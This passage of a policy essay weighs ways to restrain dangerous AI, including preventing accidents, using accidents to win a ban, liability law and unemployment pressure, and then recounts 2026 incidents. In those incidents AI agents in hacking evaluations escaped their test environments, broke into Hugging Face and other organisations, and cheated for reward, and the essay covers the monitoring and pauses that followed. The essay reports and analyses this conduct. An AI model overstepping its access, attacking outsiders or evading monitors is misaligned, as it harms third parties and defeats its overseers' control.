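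A plateau far above present systems would also call for different work from an early one. AI might stop improving before it could destroy humanity but still be able to cripple a country's hospitals or help someone start a pandemic. Besides fixing faulty medical software and limiting misinformation, people would need strong defences against cyberattacks, careful screening of DNA orders and reliable ways to detect and shut down a misbehaving system.

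## Preventing accidents or using them to win a ban

Before governments ban AI that could destroy humanity, they have to agree that the danger is real and find a way to act together. Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. People might reason their way to a ban, much as they came to reject slavery. AI systems might persuade us to adopt one. Or accidents might frighten governments into acting. Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents among the most likely routes, which creates a problem for safety researchers because much of their work aims to make accidents rarer.

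The paper illustrates the problem with a story called the Crucial Scenario. In 2030, an AI system is powerful enough to destroy a small city, and only a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI research. By 2040, companies have built a stronger system that can get past the safeguard, and it destroys humanity. Without the safeguard, the world would have lost a city but might have banned the research that led to the later disaster.

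How much harm a safeguard does by making a ban less likely depends on how likely the accident was to produce a ban and how badly humanity needs one. But the safeguard also prevents the harm the accident would have done, and people would benefit from AI while a ban was delayed. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. They point out that preventing a particular accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and that it spares the people who would have been hurt.

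If one simply counts lives, however, "hardly" has to mean very little. For the restraint fan, whose risk of doom is .4788, each extra percentage point of restraint cuts that risk by about 0.68 points. A city of 100,000 people is about 0.00125% of a world population of eight billion. By this count, the city's destruction would save more lives than it took if it raised the chance of a lasting ban by just 0.002 percentage points. Nobody could measure an effect that small, or even tell whether it was positive, since a government might respond to the loss of a city by building stronger AI to defend the others. The calculation can't justify letting any accident happen, but it does show that anyone who wants to rule this out needs a better reason than the small size of the effect.

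The Crucial Scenario also relies on two assumptions that make prevention look worse than it probably is. It assumes that the safeguard of 2030 won't help against the system of 2040, but Sterri and Skjelbred observe that people who prevent minor accidents learn something about preventing catastrophic ones. It also assumes that a foiled attack on a city changes nobody's mind, although Cappelen and colleagues themselves think a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. If the engineers who stopped the system published clear evidence of the attempted attack, governments might act without a city being destroyed.

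### Turning an accident into a ban

Cappelen and colleagues call the usual approach accident prevention. They propose an alternative, accident leveraging, which means raising the chance that any accident or near-accident that does happen leads to a ban on dangerous AI research. For example, campaigners might draft a treaty in advance or train investigators who can quickly establish what an AI system did. Cappelen and colleagues also advise blaming the AI industry as a whole rather than singling out a few bad companies.

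Some invented numbers show how prevention and leveraging interact. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious accident while a ban is still possible, and a 10% chance that such an accident would lead to a ban. Suppose also that prevention halves the first figure and leveraging raises the second to 25%.

| Strategy | Chance of an accident | Chance that it leads to a ban | Chance of a ban by this route |
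|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Prevention only | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Leveraging only | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Both | 20% | 25% | 5% |

Preparing to use an accident to win a ban raises the chance of a ban here by as much as making the accident certain would, and it hurts nobody. It also sharpens the conflict with prevention. Halving the risk of an accident lowers the chance of a ban by two percentage points if nobody has prepared, and by five if somebody has. But doing both still gives a better chance of a ban than doing neither, with half the risk of an accident.

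Not every accident would lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues think the most obvious factor is size, since a tiny mishap is unlikely to stop AI research, while the survivors of an accident that killed half of humanity would surely ban AI. But larger accidents are also less likely, and the largest might leave no civilisation to impose a ban. An AI system must also have clearly caused the accident, and there must be no easy fix. People will be tempted to blame human error, or to believe that engineers can remove whatever feature went wrong.

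Blame for harm involving AI will often be hard to assign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that responsibility may lie with an AI system's user, owner or manufacturer rather than the system itself. It cites a database of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A ban on AI research is not the obvious response to an incident when there is a criminal to blame.

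The same paper warns that if a treaty's limits stay in force for as long as AI incidents continue, someone who wants to keep the limits can stage an incident. Cappelen and colleagues mention faked accidents as one way a ban might come about, but don't recommend them. Faking an accident would be dishonest. It would also be a poor basis for a ban that has to last thousands of years, because if the fake were exposed, every opponent of the ban would have a reason to distrust real evidence.

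Even a real and unmistakable accident might not stop a race. Cappelen and colleagues hope that it would give rivals a Schelling point, an obvious option they could agree on without long negotiations, such as banning the capability that caused the harm. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mathematically models a race to build advanced AI in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so fearing it more does not change how much either gains by leading instead of following. A competitor that trusts its own system more than its rival's may even speed up to keep the rival from finishing first. In this model, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the rewards, for instance by making companies pay for the harm they cause.

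### What past accidents did

The historical record supports accident leveraging less than the paper suggests. One of its examples is the German airship Hindenburg, which caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. Cappelen and colleagues credit the disaster with ending the development of airships. But a better alternative was already being developed, and the world lost little by giving up airships, since by 1939 Pan American was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat.

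Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, is a more useful case because people have studied its effects closely. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open while the instruments showed it as closed. Cooling water escaped, and one of the reactors partly melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people in the area received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation dose of a chest X-ray, and researchers detected no health effects. The commission responded with stricter design requirements, better operator training and at least two resident inspectors at every plant, but did not ban nuclear power.

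Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless say that nobody has built a nuclear power plant from scratch in the United States since the accident. That is now misleading at best. Two new reactors started up in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). Axios' *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations* (2024) notes that they were the first in the country built from scratch in more than thirty years. The claim is true only if a "plant" must be on a new site, because the new reactors stand beside two that opened in 1987 and 1989.

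A long lull did follow the accident, but it had probably begun earlier. The energy researchers Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey pointed out in *Three Mile Island* (2013) that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Their earlier essay, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, describes the industry's other troubles. Utilities had planned for electricity demand to grow by 7% a year, but after the oil shocks it grew by about 3%, which left the country with far more generating capacity than it needed. Interest rates reached about 20%. A 1978 law also opened the way for independent companies to compete with the utilities. Utilities placed their last order for a new reactor that year, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

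Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident raised costs, caused delays and damaged trust in an industry that had promised such an accident could not happen, but they think the other causes together mattered more. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and late reactors, without a comparable accident.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view, that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the American fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. Both accounts raise problems for supporters of accident leveraging. If Koomey and Hultman are right, the accident mostly hurt an industry already in decline, whereas AI companies are growing fast. If Poberejsky and Gex are right, an accident that injured nobody changed the course of a technology, but in a way that may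 have killed far more people than it saved. That would be a reason not to assume that whatever restriction a frightened public demands will be a good one, though it would not count against a ban on AI that really would destroy humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues themselves offer cars as a counterexample. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet cars keep getting bigger and governments have not banned most of the devices that pollute. The number of deaths evidently doesn't determine whether a technology gets banned. These deaths happen a few at a time, from familiar causes, and people depend on the technology that causes them. AI may come to resemble cars more than airships as people build their lives and businesses around it.

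The paper acknowledges that none of its successful examples has lasted close to a thousand years. A shock may produce a moratorium, but something else would have to sustain it after most people had forgotten the shock.

### If no clear warning comes

Sterri and Skjelbred think the greatest practical weakness of accident leveraging is that a usable accident may never happen. An AI system with dangerous goals might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, and only then attack people. The first serious accident would then come too late for anyone to use it to win a ban.

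Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares add that any disaster humanity survives will probably come from a much weaker kind of AI than the kind they fear. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond by arguing for more powerful AI, either to defend against pandemics or because a smarter model would have seen through the terrorist's requests. Yudkowsky and Soares think people have already ignored several warnings. In laboratory tests, AI systems have lied and tried to escape, and each time observers could say that the setting was artificial or the behavior was rare.

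Yudkowsky and Soares offer Covid-19 as evidence that even an enormous shock may not lead to the obvious reform. They argue that the mere possibility that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, which researchers could not rule out, should have been enough to stop experiments that make viruses deadlier. But in August 2025 such research was continuing with few restrictions. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the pandemic may even have made a ban harder by turning the subject into a partisan issue.

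The same essay contains a better precedent for leveraging accidents. After the attacks of September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opportunity. A minor AI disaster might likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in several governments already had a plan ready. Like Cappelen and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want people to prepare for warnings, but they think the existing evidence already justifies a halt and that waiting for a disaster is a mistake.

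Preparation has to include explaining to the public, before an accident, why a small AI failure might foreshadow a large one. People who have never heard this will probably blame the accident on a software fault, a careless operator or sabotage, and most may have lost interest by the time investigators find the real cause. The AI incidents of 2026 and the bills that followed them are a first test of whether warnings lead to restraint. Even if they don't, or if no clear warning ever arrives, explaining the danger and drafting a workable ban will still be useful, because winning a ban through argument requires both.

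### Licences before release or damages after harm

The choice between prevention and leveraging also affects what kind of law to support. Licensing requires a company to show that its model is safe enough before releasing it, while liability lets the company release the model but makes it pay for any harm the model does. Both have precedents in nuclear power, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Nuclear developers must show in advance that certain risks stay below fixed thresholds, and special rules govern who pays after an accident and how much.

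Cappelen and colleagues say that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability, because it is less likely to prevent accidents. That is an odd reason to favor liability law, whose main modern purpose is deterrence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University whose work they cite, wants liability because it would make AI companies more careful.

Under existing American law, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts don't count refraining from building the system as a reasonable precaution. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil therefore proposes strict liability, under which the company pays even if it was careful. He compares advanced AI in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which courts already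 impose strict liability.

Strict liability still doesn't cover the worst cases. Nobody can sue after human extinction. A disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance, and Weil's article in Noema explains that beyond that point the company has no financial reason to care how much worse things get. He proposes that when a smaller accident reveals the larger danger, courts make the company pay for that danger through punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victims.

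Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident costing $1 billion, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a related catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which no company could pay. The expected cost is $10 million for the accident and $100 million for the catastrophe. If the company expects to pay only for the accident, it will ignore most of the danger. A court can correct this by adding $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens. A 1 in 100 chance of paying that sum costs the company $100 million on average, which gives it a reason to take the catastrophe into account.

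American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that might have happened but did not. Weil thinks legislatures would probably have to change these rules. He also wants legislatures to require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a company could not train or release the model until it had persuaded an insurer that the risk was acceptable. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurance can reduce accidents but not deliberate attacks.

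A commenter on Weil's essay objected that the scheme might discourage only small incidents, and Weil accepted part of the point. Companies that expect few small accidents before a catastrophe will expect to pay little in damages, so the threat won't restrain them. They might also work to prevent the small accidents that would cost them money while doing little to prevent the catastrophe. Weil's formula would therefore give heavy weight to how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. Courts would need technical evidence of this, which nobody can yet supply with much confidence.

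This concession matters for the Crucial Scenario because a company that eliminates only small accidents also eliminates the warnings that might have led to a ban. Badly designed liability could therefore be as bad for restraint as any safety technology. If liability law works as Weil intends, it will also prevent accidents, which would largely remove Cappelen and colleagues' reason for preferring it.

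Liability could help restraint in another way, without causing more accidents. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records and can end with a public finding that its system caused the harm, which would provide the clear attribution that accident leveraging needs. A licensing law could do much the same if it required companies to report accidents and near-accidents to an independent investigator.

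### Whether leveraging means allowing harm

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may turn out to be unnecessary. They describe such a strategy as morally close to terrorism. Vredenburgh makes the objection more precise with the example of a regulator who fears that AI will destroy humanity but knows that no party can get a ban through. The regulator believes an accident would change this, and so chooses to read the safety rules as requiring very little. This uses the people who then die as a mere means, because the plan works only if somebody is harmed.

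A regulator who enforced the rules just as loosely in the hope of economic growth would not be using anyone in this way, because growth doesn't depend on anyone dying. Vredenburgh relies here on the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm a person intends as worse than harm they merely foresee. But a regulator who isn't aiming at an accident has no reason to expect one large enough to bring about a ban and small enough for humanity to survive. Vredenburgh concludes that if decision-makers respect this moral limit, survival by this route is largely a matter of luck.

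Cappelen and colleagues answer that leveraging an accident means working hard for a ban after it has happened, which neither causes accidents nor allows them. They grant that anyone who does less than the utmost to prevent accidents allows them in a loose sense, but in that sense everybody allows accidents all the time. In the sense that matters morally, people typically allow an accident when they know they could have prevented it and others ordinarily expect them to help.

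This is a good defence of a campaigner who writes a treaty and keeps it ready, or of a scientist who investigates an accident and publishes the findings, but a poor defence of legislators who choose liability over licensing because liability prevents fewer accidents. The public expects legislators to protect it. They would not know which accident a licence would have prevented, but that hardly excuses them. Similarly, a transport minister who left the crash barriers off a mountain road, hoping that a bus crash would win support for a railway, would hardly be excused by not knowing which bus would crash.

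Cappelen and colleagues say only that supporters of leveraging "may have reason" to favour liability, so they could hold that stronger reasons usually outweigh this one. It would be simpler to drop the claim. Accident leveraging doesn't require more accidents, and it would be much less persuasive if people learned that its supporters wanted them. Sterri and Skjelbred similarly argue that it is hard to use an accident credibly as an argument for safety if you did nothing to prevent it.

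### A ban as a precaution

Governments might not need an accident to justify a ban if they apply the precautionary principle, which roughly rules out any policy with a high enough chance of causing very serious harm. European regulators already use the principle, and human extinction would count as very serious harm. Vredenburgh doubts that the principle would lead to a ban, because the result of applying it depends on how many decisions a government considers together.

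Suppose the principle forbids any policy that carries more than a 1% risk of extinction, and each new frontier model adds 0.05 percentage points. A government that assessed forty models as a single policy would have to stop, because together they add two points, but one that assessed each model separately would never reach the threshold and would see large benefits each time. The principle does not specify which approach to take. Real thresholds are also vague, which makes it easy to believe that one more model makes no difference. Vredenburgh expects politicians to assess each model separately, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

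Cappelen and colleagues agree with much of this as a description of politics, and add that a European ban would not stop the United States or China. But they think the principle, properly applied, would eventually require a ban. Each year's development makes later development more likely, because people come to depend on AI and find it harder to give up. A government should therefore count some of the later risk when deciding whether to allow development today. They also argue that a gradually rising risk must cross the permitted level at some point, even if nobody can say exactly when.

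The first reply helps, but perhaps not enough. If approving the first of the forty models makes each of the others ten percentage points more likely to appear, the decision carries about 0.25 percentage points of risk instead of 0.05, which is still far below 1%. The second reply is more practical, provided that governments set the trigger before they reach it. They could agree on a limit for the total risk, or for a measurable capability that stands in for it, and count every new model towards that limit. Somebody would still have to persuade them to sign while the danger seemed remote, which is the difficulty that accidents were supposed to overcome.

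### A ban driven by lost jobs

In Sterri and Skjelbred's alternative, mass unemployment rather than an accident creates the pressure to restrict AI. If AI displaces workers faster than they can find new jobs or retrain, many will be out of work at once, and some may decide that retraining is pointless because AI will take the next job too. Politicians cannot easily dismiss mass unemployment as a technical fault. Anger over it could unite trade unions with small businesses and other groups that have never shown much interest in AI safety, and labour movements might coordinate across borders better than a small community of safety experts could. Together they might demand that governments freeze AI at a level where it can't threaten jobs, which would protect humanity as a side effect.

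The strategy depends on jobs disappearing quickly. When job losses come gradually, workers have time to move into new industries, governments can calm workers with small concessions, and people who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not keeping up. Sterri and Skjelbred accept the uncomfortable implication that, in the short run, supporters of a ban might have to favour fast automation and oppose measures that cushion it, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI and a universal basic income.

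They call this ethically dubious, but less so than exploiting accidents, because society generally lets firms replace workers with machines if they give proper notice. The comparison is only partly convincing. Society tolerates automation largely because most people expect to benefit in the long run. A campaigner who opposes unemployment support so that workers will suffer enough to revolt is using those workers much as Vredenburgh's regulator uses accident victims.

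Sterri and Skjelbred also list ways the plan could increase the risk of doom. Skilled people who are unemployed and aggrieved might misuse AI. Economic misery might bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to agree, and rising tension between countries could lead to war. Secrecy is another problem. Campaigners who had encouraged automation could not credibly lead the protests against it, so one group would have to speed it up while another organised the workers. The plan might collapse if the workers found out.

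Cappelen and colleagues make four points in reply. They first repeat that accident leveraging does not involve causing the harm it uses, implicitly contrasting it with deliberately hastening job losses. They then argue that unrest over automation seems to have delayed machines in the past without permanently stopping them. The Luddites, English textile workers who fought new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed. The best counterexample they offer is New Jersey, where a law that they say grew out of worries about automation still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol, but this is a small precedent for a worldwide ban on a technology worth trillions of dollars.

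Third, Cappelen and colleagues doubt whether unrest in one region would produce a ban that covered the others. Unemployed Americans have little influence on Chinese policy, and any country that kept developing AI could expect faster growth than those that stopped. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that workers elsewhere would foresee the same thing happening to them and join in, but a global ban would still require governments everywhere to respond to the same pressure at about the same time. Finally, fast automation makes AI harder to remove, because firms that have rebuilt themselves around it cannot easily go back. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure whether this outweighs the extra public support for a ban.

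Sterri and Skjelbred's defence of the plan's timing raises a further difficulty. To the objection that dangerous AI might arrive before mass unemployment, they reply that investors will pay for more powerful models only if existing ones earn money, so widespread automation should come first. If so, helping firms automate faster would also help pay for the more powerful models. Workers who lost their jobs would have most reason to demand limits on the AI that replaced them, but Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban on using AI, without a ban on research, would let companies keep building more dangerous systems until the restrictions failed.

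## What the AI incidents of 2026 did for restraint

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute each found that AI agents being tested had attacked outsiders' computer systems. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) The attacks injured nobody, but they were the kind of near-accident that Cappelen and colleagues think might be enough to cause a ban. By early December, companies and governments had had more than four months to respond.

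### What the agents did

The most serious case began at OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents taking a test of hacking skill escaped their closed environment, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. The intrusion began around 10 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

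The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the software it distributes or copied its databases in bulk. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these findings cover only what the company examined.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. In the worst, Anthropic's model Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, which its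 first search had missed.

On 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which counts 19 such cases in 122 attempts at two tests between 25 and 28 July. The attacks failed, and the institute knows of no harm. But the activity began four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Even the institute, which specialises in these dangers, was still giving agents access to the open internet with some safety filters switched off.

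### How well they served as warnings

An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it and if there is no easy fix. All these incidents did very little harm, so the argument for taking them more seriously depends on a forecast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He may be right, but accidents were supposed to persuade people whom forecasts had not, and the incident would frighten politicians only if they already believed his forecast.

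AI's responsibility is clearest in the Hugging Face incident, where agents took what OpenAI calls "dangerous actions that no human directed". Anthropic's cases are less clear. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left a connection open, so Claude mostly assumed that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although one of its models recognised that a target was real and attacked it anyway. The British institute had deliberately created permissive conditions. All three organisations were testing models without the full safeguards of a released product, so anyone who wanted to could blame human error.

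There also seemed to be a fix. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Models were also less likely to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of a hundred or more, when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. However, OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their success in detecting it is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. OpenAI also traced part of the behaviour to training that had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which is harder to correct than an open internet connection.

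The most immediate result was better accident prevention. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. When an alarm indicates that an agent may have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have thirty minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. These are sensible fixes, but in the Crucial Scenario, safeguards of this kind keep a danger from becoming visible enough to provoke a ban.

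### Who called for a slowdown, and why

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", meaning that companies should continue training but take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He wanted every frontier company to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states.

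Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to admitting evaluators, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said progress would still be rapid but should be slower than it could be. Elon Musk, who founded a rival AI company, replied that Amodei was "right", TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported.

None of this was a call for a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His plan is meant to give alignment research more time. It would contribute to restraint mainly by creating inspectors and agreements that a later ban could use.

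Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, and the Hugging Face incident was the second. The first was that AI had begun to play a large part in building the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Both leading companies had raised this concern before anyone disclosed an incident. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). The following week, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could help slow it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

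By 16 July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published arguments for regulation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) also reports that the US government had intervened twice in five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Governments and companies were therefore already moving towards some form of control.

The slogan came from a statement that AI company employees published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). That phrase refers to AI-run research, not to agents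 that escape from tests. Collecting so many signatures across rival companies also probably took longer than a week. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found from the signers' published comments that they were far from united.

The argument reached a much larger audience in early September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years as a researcher, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

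Amodei's essay appeared within days of the resignation, which TechRadar presented as the trigger for the executives' calls. The resignation may well explain why several of them spoke up in the same week, but it is less likely to explain what they proposed, since Amodei's reasons predated it and OpenAI had already paused some training in August.

OpenAI's pause is more informative than any of the statements because it delayed real work. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It later suspended reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI cited both the incident and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

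Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI's safety policy already committed it to pausing development when a model reached the critical level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". At least part of the delay would therefore probably have happened anyway, and a rule OpenAI had written in advance may have done as much to cause it as the shock of the break-in. Such rules are fragile, however, when a company can rewrite them. Axios reported that in February Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause.

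The incident probably made slowing down seem more urgent. In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, and by September its chief executive wanted to use it. But AI-run research was also advancing over those months, and Amodei does not say in his essay whether either reason would have been enough on its own.

### Opposition and the problem of coordination

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. So did President Trump, who said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. China's government called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported. Amodei had made them easy to attack by warning, in an essay that asked for global coordination, that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. A government is unlikely to join an agreement whose main advocate hopes it will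 keep that government behind.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown designed by the leading company might also protect its lead, and suspicion of that motive makes it harder to win public support for even good limits.

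Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, drew yet another lesson from the incident. He called for open collaboration, "with broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's programme of resilience, and it could mean spreading powerful models more widely.

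Companies that wanted to slow down also faced competitive and legal obstacles. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement that progress might need to slow but that no company could risk slowing alone. Competitors could agree to slow down together, but such an agreement could violate antitrust law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an unlawful agreement through their public support for slowing down, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

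Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations that a voluntary slowdown requires. A law setting the same limit for every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

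### What governments did

Some officials used the incidents much as supporters of accident leveraging would want. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote that the agents' behaviour "should serve as a warning shot to us all". By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer described that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

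| Type of response | What officials proposed or did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Power to block individual dangerous models, in all three congressional proposals | Not law |
| Licence | Approval before the release of an advanced model, in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Not law |
| Liability | Developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties, in the SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
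| Inspection | Government evaluators inside companies, in the SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| Inspection | Internal controls, audits and board oversight, in the White House accord | Voluntary |
| Inspection | European Commission investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned |
| Talks | A US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Agreed, with no published limit on AI |

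The entry under "ban" is much weaker than restraint, since a power to block one dangerous model does not prohibit developing AI that could destroy humanity. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting capabilities in general, because it would let the government require limits on how fast they grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would have begun in June 2028, at least nine months after the period when Amodei feared agents might become able to take over the internet. The remaining proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

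The White House moved faster by asking for less. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the accord on "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown, but the accord called for audits rather than a slower pace, which may help explain why Meta signed. According to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026), the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A binding version would still mainly help oversight.

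Since 2 August, the European Union's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Legislators passed the Act in 2024, so the 2026 incidents did not cause it, but they gave the Commission an occasion to use its new powers.

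Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act. If they are right, the Act does not cover any of the incidents, since all of them involved tests rather than products that customers were using.

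The United States and China began the talks at a summit in September, which Axios covered that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither government has accepted a limit on what it may build, but the channel for incidents could still be valuable. If a dangerous agent escaped in one country, early notice might help the other contain it, and shared evidence about the incident would make a later agreement easier to reach.

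By 5 December 2026, the incidents had led to no binding limit on AI capabilities. Companies had chosen the existing limits themselves: OpenAI's August pause, the hold on its largest run, and a training delay at Anthropic. Lotz (2026) reported the Anthropic delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause as a possible model for handling later dangers. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that nothing guarantees the companies will give themselves enough time.

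### Why the year cannot settle the question

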